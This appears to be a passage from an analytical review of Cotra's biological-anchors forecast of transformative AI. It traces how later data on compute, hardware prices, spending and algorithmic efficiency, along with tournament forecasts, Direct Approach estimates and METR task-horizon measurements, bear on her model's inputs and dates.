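In a comment on Barnett's post, Heim agreed that the hardware forecasts were the least informed part of the report and said this was partly why he had begun to study compute. *Transformative AI and Compute* adds that computation may be easier to measure than data or algorithmic innovation. Heim also cites demand for this work from people who used the model. Cotra had said she would be "very excited" to see someone work out when and why hardware progress would end, and suggested hardware and algorithmic progress as good topics for newcomers to the field. She did not suggest measuring horizon length there, and it is hard to see what data a newcomer could have collected on it.

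Few AI developers reported how much computation they had used. Heim asked them to publish that figure, along with the number and type of chips, the number format and the approximate cost. Without this information, researchers had to estimate the total either from the size of a model and its training data or from the number of chips, the training time and an assumed rate of use. Heim thought such estimates were probably good enough for trends over several years if each was within a factor of ten of the true value. An error of that size is small beside a trend that covers many orders of magnitude.

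*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiled estimates of training compute for 123 notable systems dating back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, based on 15 systems, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months. Another analyst had found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much computation as the largest system of 2017.

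Sevilla and colleagues explained the conflict by separating two groups that earlier analyses had mixed. From late 2015, large companies trained a few systems with far more computation than the rest of the field, and the computation used for these systems then grew more slowly, doubling about every 10 months. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose the members of the large-scale group by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold. The main analysis included only 16 of these systems and gave an interval of 8 to 17 months for the doubling time, so the slower growth could have been noise.

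Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months gives growth of 5.3 OOM, 6 months gives 3 OOM, and 10 months gives 1.8 OOM, so the choice of dataset changed a five-year projection by more than a factor of a thousand. Cotra had cited OpenAI's trend in support of her $1 billion run, but she assumed slower growth. Her spending and price inputs together imply a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is 3.1 OOM above GPT-3 and almost exactly what the 6-month trend gives. It is also close to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4, released that year.

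The dollar figures took longer to establish. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) combined compute estimates with chip prices for 124 systems and found that the cost of the final training run had grown about 0.5 OOM a year since 2009. The true cost of any one system could be several times higher or lower than its estimate. Among the largest systems, the cost grew only about 0.2 OOM a year, doubling every year and a half. That is still faster than Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years from 2025 onwards.

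In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models. It found that price-performance, measured in FLOP per second per dollar, doubled every 2.46 years overall. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers typically used and 2.95 years for the best GPU available at each date. Cotra had considered her guess of 2.5 years the one most likely to be knowably mistaken, but it was about right. Barnett's slower rate looked wrong, at least for the recent past.

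Hobbhahn later withdrew his pessimism about hardware. In an update to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he explained that he had measured performance on 32-bit numbers, while AI developers had moved to shorter formats and to chips with special circuits for them. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a doubling time of 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs. Since 2023, Epoch AI has measured growth of 1.49x a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling as a new generation of chips took over.

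Cotra's starting level was much less accurate than her rate. In 2022 she raised her figure for 2025 almost tenfold, from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. She had based the original on a chip whose successor was two to three times as powerful, and on rental prices two to three times higher than large companies pay. She had also assumed that developers use a third of a chip's capacity, but they had come to use about half. These corrections were each modest, but all three raised the figure. In the same update she judged a $1 billion training run by 2025 a little less likely, because the value of technology companies had fallen. The first revision raises the projected size of the largest run and the second lowers it, so the accuracy of her total for 2025 is weaker evidence for the separate inputs than it seems.

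**Algorithmic efficiency.** Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found a flaw in the method behind Cotra's main source, in which Hernandez and Brown measured progress towards one fixed target, the accuracy of AlexNet. The estimated rate of progress could vary about tenfold depending on the target chosen. Newer algorithms seem to save little if an old design can reach the target with a little extra computation, but they seem to account for nearly all the progress if the target is so hard that an old design might need an almost unlimited amount.

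Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted an equation to the published results of a large set of image classifiers, relating accuracy to training compute, the amount of data and the year. The year term captures improvement that extra compute and data do not explain. In the fitted equation, one year of progress raises effective compute about as much as multiplying physical compute by 2.8. Their headline estimate is similar, with the compute required for a given accuracy halving every 9 months, or falling by a factor of 2.5 a year.

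Of the three measurements, this one changed the model most. A halving time of 9 months adds 0.40 OOM a year to effective compute, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 under Cotra's assumption. If her other two inputs stay the same, total growth rises from about 0.36 OOM a year to 0.64, and a gap of 10 OOM takes 16 years to close instead of 28. (Her ceiling on algorithmic gains would lengthen the shorter wait somewhat.)

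The evidence was still thin. The 95% interval ran from 4 to 25 months, and its slow end just reached the fast end of Cotra's range. The data also came from image classification, so her argument about narrow benchmarks still applied. Kokotajlo countered that comparisons on existing benchmarks miss cases where new methods produce entirely new capabilities. Neither could say how large the effect they described was, and later work on language models has not removed the doubts about measuring efficiency.

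By early 2023, researchers had at least one dataset for each trend input. The data supported Cotra's hardware rate, suggested that spending was growing faster than the rate she assumed for the years after 2025, and gave good reason to doubt her efficiency rate. Epoch AI gathered the series into a public dashboard because, according to its announcement, the data had been "scattered across multiple papers".

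### A tournament on the same inputs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, gave an outside view of how predictable the trends were. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 experts on existential risk or related subjects. Some questions resembled the trend inputs in Cotra's model closely enough for Hadshar to enter the answers in it, but none concerned the training-requirements distribution.

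The table below shows the superforecasters' median answers, with the range from their 5th to 95th percentile estimates. The last column gives later estimates by Epoch AI and, for algorithmic efficiency, by Erdil and Besiroglu.

| Input | Cotra | Tournament median (range) | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025 (2022 update) | 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 |
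| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2.6 to 7.5) | 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 ($10 million to $70 million) | About $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years (6.7 to 11.2) | About 7 months |
| Halving time of required compute | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (1.5 to 3.4) | 9 months |

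The tournament's questions did not exactly match Cotra's inputs. They used the retail price of a chip, though large buyers pay perhaps a half or a third of that. On algorithms, they covered only ImageNet, and only up to 2030. Each of the three key questions was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters.

These differences do not explain the forecasts' errors. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was nearly three times the top of the tournament's range for 2024. GPT-4 cost more in 2022 than the median forecast for the most expensive run by the end of 2024. Hadshar found it striking that these forecasts had already failed, even though the superforecasters made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. Multiplying the median forecasts for cost and FLOP per dollar gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest run in 2024, about a twentieth of what xAI used for Grok 4 a year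 later.

The written rationales partly explain this. Several forecasters relied on old price data and predicted future prices above current ones. On spending, many multiplied the current cost by a modest factor, and one argument was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for some years. Forecasters who gave higher numbers tended to start, as Cotra had, from what companies could afford or what earlier national megaprojects had cost.

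Hadshar then ran Cotra's model with the tournament's inputs but left the requirement unchanged. The "aggressive" version uses the most favourable end of the range for every input, and the "conservative" version uses the least favourable.

| Trend inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Tournament, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
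| Tournament, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Tournament, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Spending made the largest difference. If spending starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, the largest training run in 2050 costs about $300 million. Cotra's $1 billion, doubling every 2.5 years, would reach $1 trillion by then if her spending ceiling did not slow the growth. The gap is roughly 3 orders of magnitude. Slower hardware progress added to the delay, and the tournament's faster algorithmic progress offset only part of it.

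Hadshar also tested slower algorithmic progress than the tournament predicted. Lengthening the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, in line with Cotra's own adjustment for narrow benchmarks, did not significantly change the results. Because the test did not cover faster progress, it did not show that algorithmic efficiency hardly mattered. That input later accounted for the model's largest error.

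Replacing the criticized point estimates with ranges helps only if someone has good evidence about how wide the ranges should be. The tournament's superforecasters supplied ranges, but their range for price-performance excluded a value that was already true in 2023, and even their aggressive figure for spending had costs doubling only every 6.7 years. A model with these ranges would have reported more uncertainty and still pointed in the wrong direction.

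The medians in the table also don't show what the superforecasters believed about transformative AI. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070, defined as annual growth of more than 15% in the world economy, was 3.75%. Cotra's model gives about 35% with their trend inputs. They evidently rejected something else in the model, perhaps its compute requirement or the step from affordable computation to an economic transformation. The tournament didn't ask about either.

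### Kokotajlo and Hadshar on which input matters

Hadshar also gave a personal view of which inputs were more plausible, siding mostly with Cotra on hardware and spending and with the tournament on algorithms. Those choices gave a probability of about 53% that the computation would be affordable by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%.

In the comments, Kokotajlo objected that the exercise had left out the training-requirements distribution, which he considered both the most important input and the most subjective. With a distribution he found reasonable and the rest of Cotra's model unchanged, the median came out at around 2030. He added that a distribution more extreme than Cotra's could push the date as far into the future as anyone liked. He considered the tournament comparison good practice for the real work of thinking about the training requirement.

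Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and ultimately mattered more, but replied that the trends still mattered for some forecasters. The differences in hardware, spending and algorithms might be negligible under Kokotajlo's distribution, but under Cotra's, the tournament's inputs moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090.

Another commenter doubted that the trends were negligible even for Kokotajlo, arguing that he and Cotra disagreed mainly about the requirement because they roughly agreed about everything else. If Kokotajlo adopted the tournament's figures, his dates would move later too, since those figures allowed almost no growth in spending. Kokotajlo replied that the figures were too poor to adopt. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing, before GPT-3 had shown what larger models could do. The tournament's most aggressive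 forecast for a single training run in the early 2030s was only about a quarter of the computing portion of that investment.

The exchange weakens the claim that the requirement was the dominant uncertainty, but doesn't refute it. Changing the requirement moved the median by 20 years in one direction, and changing the trends moved it by 40 years in the other. These shifts don't show which input matters more, because the size of each depends on how extreme the substituted values were. Kokotajlo had published no full derivation of his distribution, and the superforecasters' spending forecast was bad.

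Which input matters more also depends on what one assumes about the other, since the wait is the gap divided by the growth rate. If the requirement is low, as Kokotajlo expected, errors in the trends change the wait very little.

A fairer comparison uses the full uncertainty about each input. With Cotra's requirement fixed, the tournament's ranges put the median anywhere from about 2065 to beyond 2100, a spread of at least 35 years. With Cotra's growth rate fixed, the training-requirements distribution, which spans about 20 orders of magnitude, covers more than 50 years. The requirement was still the larger source of spread, but the trends added decades. Cotra's published probabilities left out that uncertainty about the trends, so part of the requirement's apparent dominance came from how she built the model.

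Evidence could also reduce one of the two kinds of uncertainty faster than the other. Within a year of the tournament, Epoch AI's estimates showed that the tournament's figures for chip prices and training costs were too pessimistic. In 2023 nobody had comparable data for choosing between Cotra's distribution and Kokotajlo's.

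## 2022 to 2026: attempts to narrow the requirement with evidence

Cotra was among the first to revise the requirement. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave transformative AI a probability of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040. The time between her 10% and 60% dates also shrank, from about 32 years to about 24 (2026 to 2050).

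In 2020 Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 15%. She later raised it to 35%, which multiplies the odds by about three. As she noted, this implies that everything she had seen and thought since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it does not. She listed her reasons for the change roughly in order of importance, and the top three were all new arguments about the compute requirement.

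### A lower bar

The most important change was in what the model had to be able to do. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought the model only had to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering, because models that did this work could then build the more general system. If the field needed ten years to produce an AI scientist, and these models made the field ten times faster, it would need only one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

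The new bar also shortened the effective horizon length. Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because of meta-learning, meaning practice at learning skills that take people a long time to master. She now thought the first transformative models could do without it, since a coding model could learn slowly from the large amount of existing code. Code also suits this kind of training because much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and experimenting behind it. She added a hypothesis called GPT-N, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second, compared with the 32 seconds on which her short-horizon hypothesis had centred. Because the compute requirement is proportional to the horizon, GPT-N needs about 1.5 OOM less compute.

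Very little of this came from new measurements. Cotra credited the arguments to discussions with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano, Kokotajlo and others, and she said she had seen little evidence that the meta-learning she had in mind needed less compute than she had thought. She said such evidence might be a model that trains on several video games and then learns to play a new one decently within a few hours, or one that handles language well after reading only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime. She rejected two results that others had cited. Language models could pick up a translation task from two examples, but she considered the task too short to count because a bilingual person would also see the pattern at once. The game-playing system EfficientZero needed a couple of hours to learn basic facts about each game that a person grasps in under a minute.

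Those examples weaken the claim that nobody could measure the requirement. No dataset contained the horizon length of a transformative model, but Cotra could name experiments that would have changed her estimate, and researchers could run them long before anyone trained such a model. Her estimate fell because she had picked an easier job for the model to do, not because of such experiments.

The evidence she did cite had modest effects. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, which made her slightly more confident in her assumption that scaling up 2020 methods had an 80% chance of working at some large but not astronomical amount of computation. Progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' predictions, though she was unsure how much weight to give this. On the other hand, she was surprised that companies had not found more commercial uses for language models.

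Cotra's changes to the trend inputs included the tenfold correction to hardware prices and an allowance for investment and automation speeding up research. But a commenter on Astral Codex Ten later counted about five changes in the update and observed that none simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. A reader had asked Cotra about that rate in 2022, because newer data suggested that efficiency was doubling every year and she had assumed it doubled every two and a half years. She moved her date largely by revising the quantity with the least data behind it, rather than this rate.

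The update shifted the distribution towards lower requirements and replaced one judgement about which job AI would need to do with another. The narrower band of dates is weak evidence that anyone knew more. Cotra expected her numbers to be "pretty volatile" and described social pressure in both directions. Large revisions would make her earlier views look unreasonable, but most of her social circle expected transformative AI soon, and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early. One reader also noticed an odd dip in her forecast, which put 10% of the probability before 2026, 5% between 2026 and 2030, and 20% between 2030 and 2036.

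### A measurement with no agreed direction

Cotra's formula had the number of data points growing as the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind produced good data about training. While developing the language model Chinchilla, they found that developers get the most from a given amount of computation by increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would then need about 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, nine times as many as in Cotra's worked example, which raises the compute requirement by roughly one order of magnitude.

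Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* were baffled that Chinchilla should push transformative AI further away, since it had shown developers how to get a better model for the same money. Chinchilla raises the compute requirement if the forecaster assumes that a transformative model must be as large as a brain, because a model of that size needs more data than Cotra had supposed. If the forecaster instead assumes that the model must reach a certain level of performance, the requirement falls because the better training method reaches that level with less computation.

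Another reader took the second view further, arguing that evolution may have made brains larger to compensate for limited experience, since an animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in information faster, which has serious drawbacks. A model much smaller than a brain might then match one, given enough data. Others replied that people learn from far fewer words than language models do, which suggests that large brains make learning faster. The scaling result was sound, but forecasters disagreed about which way it moved the requirement because nobody had established which property of the brain a transformative model had to share.

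### Training runs that did not transform the economy

Each record-breaking training run also provides a crude test of the requirement. If a developer trains a model with *C* FLOP and the economy carries on as before, either the requirement is above *C* or the run had enough computation but failed for another reason, such as poor data. If *f* is the chance that a run with enough computation fails in this way, a forecaster should multiply the probability of every requirement below *C* by *f*, leave the probabilities of higher requirements unchanged, and rescale the total to 100%.

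Cotra made a version of this cut in 2020, and later runs allow a higher cut. The table shows the effect on an invented distribution about as wide as Cotra's, with a median of 10³⁴ FLOP and a standard deviation of 4 OOM. It assumes *f* is zero, which makes the cut as strong as possible.

| Requirements ruled out | Probability removed | New median (FLOP) | New 90th percentile (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
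| None | 0% | 10³⁴·⁰ | 10³⁹·¹ |
| Below 10²⁷ | 4% | 10³⁴·² | 10³⁹·² |
| Below 10³⁰ | 16% | 10³⁴·⁸ | 10³⁹·⁵ |
| Below 10³² | 31% | 10³⁵·⁶ | 10³⁹·⁹ |

Raising the floor by five orders of magnitude, from 10²⁷ to 10³² FLOP, moves the median by 1.4 orders of magnitude. The method narrows the distribution only from below. It doesn't change the relative probabilities above the floor, and rescaling them makes very high requirements slightly more likely.

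In practice *f* is well above zero. Several runs of similar size are also not independent tests, because developers in the same year use much the same methods and data. The absence of a boom a few months after the newest runs is weak evidence, because companies need time to put a model to work.

Non-events can only push a forecast later, but Cotra's dates moved earlier as non-events accumulated because she was responding to how much the models could do. A run that produces a competent programmer and a run that produces gibberish are both non-events, but the first suggests that the threshold is closer. To use that difference, a forecaster needs a prediction of what a model should be able to do at each scale below the threshold, and the anchors supplied almost none. A biological comparison might suggest that a model was roughly as powerful as a mouse's brain, but, as Cotra put it, nobody knows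 how well a mouse would code if people had bred mice for coding over millennia. The most informative results of each training run could therefore affect her distribution only through her judgement.

### The evolution estimate

Cotra's evolution estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is one possible upper limit for the distribution. Ahuja and Schmidt checked it in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, during a 2023 mentorship programme run by Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. The estimate had some practical importance because a survey that year had found that Cotra's report was the second most common source people deferred to on AI timelines, after their own "inside view".

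Ahuja and Schmidt converted the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP. Ege Erdil, of Epoch AI, had earlier done this at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows a computation to use. Real animals compute far less efficiently, so Ahuja and Schmidt used the rate at which a human brain, or a whole human body, turns energy into computation. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ for the body, which are 4 to 6 orders of magnitude below the Landauer version but only 0.2 and 0.7 orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

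This makes almost no difference to the forecast, because Cotra gave the evolution hypothesis a weight of just 10%. Even if 2 × 10⁴⁰ were a strict upper limit for that hypothesis, it would remove only 5% or 6% of the total probability. Cutting that much from the top of the invented distribution above lowers the median by about 0.3 OOM, which is less than a year of growth at 2.5x a year. The thermodynamic method did narrow one component a little, and it's a useful check that Cotra's figure was not wildly low.

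The check leaves out a larger uncertainty, which is how much computation it would take to simulate the animals' surroundings. Rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating these as well as the animals' nervous systems. The forecaster Nuño Sempere had made this criticism, and Ahuja and Schmidt meant to extend it but found it hard to make progress.

Cotra's total works out to roughly 10²⁵ FLOP for each second of evolution. Using the same amount again to simulate the surroundings would provide about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for every square metre of the Earth's surface, which might be enough for a fairly detailed world. But it would provide only 10,000 FLOP per second for each of Cotra's 10²¹ nematodes. If every worm needed 10¹¹ FLOP per second of simulated surroundings, the total would rise by 7 orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Like horizon length, the amount of detail the worms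 needed is a matter of judgement.

Raising the evolution estimate by 7 orders of magnitude still would not move Cotra's median, because nearly all of that estimate already lies above it. The increase matters more for Karnofsky, who used the report to set outer limits on the date. If compute grows 2.5x a year, it adds nearly 18 years, and more if growth slows as Cotra expected.

### From prediction error to an upper limit

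In 2023 Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried to estimate the compute requirement from the measurable error language models make when predicting text, instead of from the brain. Barnett had sketched the idea in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, which suggested a hard upper limit of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a central estimate between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines the method with projected trends to produce dates.

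A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next, so better predictions mean lower loss. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The loss above that minimum is called the reducible loss, and it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

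Now imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely people are to write any given text, and how likely the model is to write it. As this judge reads a text by a human, each token adds evidence that a human wrote it, and the average amount per token equals the reducible loss. Going from even odds to 9 to 1 takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence. The judge therefore needs a text of about 2.2 ÷ (reducible loss) tokens. Human readers are worse at this than the ideal judge, and the slowdown factor is the number of times more text they need. Rearranging gives the target for a model whose writing should pass as human at a given length:

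reducible loss needed = 2.2 × slowdown factor ÷ text length in tokens

A scaling law, an equation fitted to the losses of many trained models, then converts the target into an amount of compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, reducible loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.154. Chinchilla, trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, had a reducible loss of about 0.24, so an ideal judge could have distinguished its text from human text after about nine tokens.

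Suppose the target is a long scientific paper of 20,000 tokens, and readers need 50 times as much text as the ideal judge to tell the model's writing from a scientist's. The reducible loss then has to fall to 0.0055, which takes 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The argument is that if readers cannot tell the model's papers from those of scientists, the model can do that part of a scientist's work. The result is an upper limit, because a model might do the work with much less computation if it could write excellent papers in a recognisably inhuman style.

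Varying the two chosen numbers gives these limits, in FLOP:

| Text length | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 | Slowdown of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 3 × 10³² | 9 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²³ |
| 20,000 tokens | 10³⁹ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| 200,000 tokens | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | 9 × 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10³⁶ |

Because the exponent is so small, a tenfold change in either number moves the limit by 6.5 OOM. The values in the table are only illustrations, but they span 22 OOM, as wide as Cotra's distribution.

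Researchers could at least measure the slowdown factor by asking people to judge texts from models with known losses. They would still have to assume that it stays the same for much better models, whose remaining flaws may be harder for people to notice. Careless readers also raise the slowdown factor, which lowers the estimate of the computation needed to do science, even though a paper can fool its readers and still report false results. If transformative AI has to make real discoveries, writing papers that pass as human work may not be enough, and in that case the calculation gives no upper limit.

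Experiments of this kind cannot determine which text length to use. Forecasters have to decide whether transforming the economy requires writing that passes as human for the length of an email, a paper or a book. Cotra faced a similar question with horizon length, and in both methods the estimate depends most on how long a piece of work the model must handle.

The extrapolation also extends almost 11 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, to 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. If the exponent were 0.18 instead of 0.154, the example would need about 1.6 orders of magnitude less compute. The target of 0.0055 is very small compared with the estimated minimum loss of 1.69, which comes from the same fitted curve.

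A reader of Barnett's later article, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, objected that he took assumptions suited to an upper limit and used the result as a complete forecast. Barnett replied that his own distribution was different because he had adjusted the limit downwards by a few orders of magnitude. It centred on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. This answers the objection, but it relies on the kind of judgement the method was meant to remove, since the scaling law does not determine how far the true requirement lies below the limit.

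Barnett's distribution is narrower than Cotra's, and its centre is about 2.5 OOM lower. Some of that gap comes from the choice of base year. At the rate Erdil and Besiroglu found for image classifiers, three years of better algorithms account for about 1.2 OOM, and faster rates could account for the whole gap. So the two methods roughly agree on the centre, but this is less reassuring because both forecasters chose their final adjustments by hand.

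The dates show the same mixture of data and judgement. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that Epoch AI's default settings gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Barnett's article, as published by Epoch AI, argued for a 47% chance before 2043. Epoch AI had warned that the model's outputs were not its staff's overall views. When the model used trend forecasts from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, it gave a 53% chance by 2070. The superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%, and Cotra's model had come closer to that figure. The tournament's experts gave 16%, while the model gave 65% using their forecasts. People who doubted that affordable computation would lead to transformative AI had little reason to change their minds when one estimate of the requirement replaced another.

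### Cotra's views after 2022

In late 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil compared their forecasts in *AI Timelines*. Their median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then were four years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. They still disagreed despite having better trend data, which Erdil had helped to produce and the other two knew well.

Cotra later told Robert Wiblin that she expected AI to automate AI research and development in the early 2030s. In January 2026 she predicted the length of software tasks that AI agents would be able to complete by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A new model had at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 test tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

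Her strongest evidence came in November 2026 from a METR study of whether AI was accelerating research at the AI company Anthropic. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reported METR's findings that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. METR removed its grounds for that second finding from the public version, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

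Cotra's 2026 calculation also largely supports an objection to her 2022 update. A reader had argued that automating AI research would speed it up less than she supposed, because experiments depend on computing power as well as people. In 2026 she estimated, with a great deal of uncertainty, that researchers would have to become about ten times faster to double the pace of overall progress. Her 2022 illustration had AI developers making the whole field ten times faster, and speeding up the researchers alone tenfold would fall well short of that. The lower requirement, automating AI research, still appears to shorten the path to transformative AI, but by less than it had seemed.

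Once automating AI research had become the milestone, forecasters could track progress toward it by measuring how much faster researchers worked, and none of these later revisions began with a number of FLOP. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) converted such measurements back into a compute requirement, using the length of tasks AI can complete, the speed-up of programmers or revenue. They wrote that the task-length method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite length does.

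## 2023 to 2026: later forecasts keep the trends and replace the anchors

The first major successor to Cotra's report, Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), kept the biological anchors. Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He needed a compute requirement for both points. For full automation he used 10³⁶ FLOP, which comes from the anchors and is about 1.5 orders of magnitude above Cotra's median for medium horizons and 2 below her median for long ones. He called the exact amount "highly uncertain" in the text that Open Philanthropy published.

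His best guess was that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, which puts the 20% point at 10³² FLOP. He interpolated between the two points. If the interpolation is even on a logarithmic scale, for example, AI could do 60% of the tasks at 10³⁴ FLOP. Nobody had measured the 10,000-fold gap, so it was a second unmeasured quantity in addition to the one already in Cotra's forecast.

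The main change in Davidson's model was that AI speeds up AI research by doing part of the work, so the growth of effective compute accelerates as automation spreads. At a steady 2.5x a year, effective compute would take ten years to grow by four orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten puts Davidson's estimate at about three years, which implies average growth of more than 20x a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the new model moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Davidson's compute requirement was higher than the middle of Cotra's distribution, so the earlier date must have come from faster growth.

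According to Alexander's comparison, Cotra and Davidson both assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, far below the rate Erdil and Besiroglu had already found for image classifiers. John Crox did not enter measured values for this rate until 2025.

*GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is from Epoch AI, which also collects the trend data. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth. Investment is endogenous, meaning that the model calculates how much the economy invests. Spending on AI, which Cotra had to assume, depends on the value of automation and the cost of expanding quickly.

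That removes one guess about trends, but GATE still has to relate effective compute to the share of tasks AI can automate. Measurements of past training runs cannot supply the upper part of that relation, because nobody has trained a model that automates most of the economy. Epoch AI published GATE as an interactive tool with adjustable parameters. This suits a model with such a large unknown, because users can see what follows from a given compute threshold for automation, although the tool is less useful for choosing that threshold.

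### Measuring finished tasks

In March 2025 METR proposed a measure that does not involve FLOP. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines an AI's 50% task time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the AI completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has this form:

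chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. For an 80% chance, (*t* ÷ *h*)^β must equal a quarter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of the 50% horizon.

An agent's success can vary widely among tasks close to its horizon. METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

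METR can add a point to the series whenever a company releases a model, and the evaluation usually takes a week or two of work. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR (2025) noted that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a doubling time of four months, an error of that size would shift a forecast by about five months. The reanalysis could not test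 whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

Extrapolating this series requires none of Epoch AI's data on chip prices, spending or algorithms. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes figures from METR's own analysis. A single curve over calendar time combines the effects of more computation, better algorithms and new training methods, so the forecaster does not have to estimate each one. However, the curve alone cannot show how much the horizon's growth would slow if spending levelled off.

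### Two different horizons

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses METR's results to judge Cotra's hypotheses. Alexander observes that AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have advanced to tasks that take hours. He concludes that this rules out the "seconds" anchor.

It would rule out the idea that an AI becomes transformative once it can do tasks lasting a few seconds. Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis was that a brain-sized model could become transformative if each useful training data point took only seconds of experience. The hypothesis set no limit on the length of the tasks the trained model could do.

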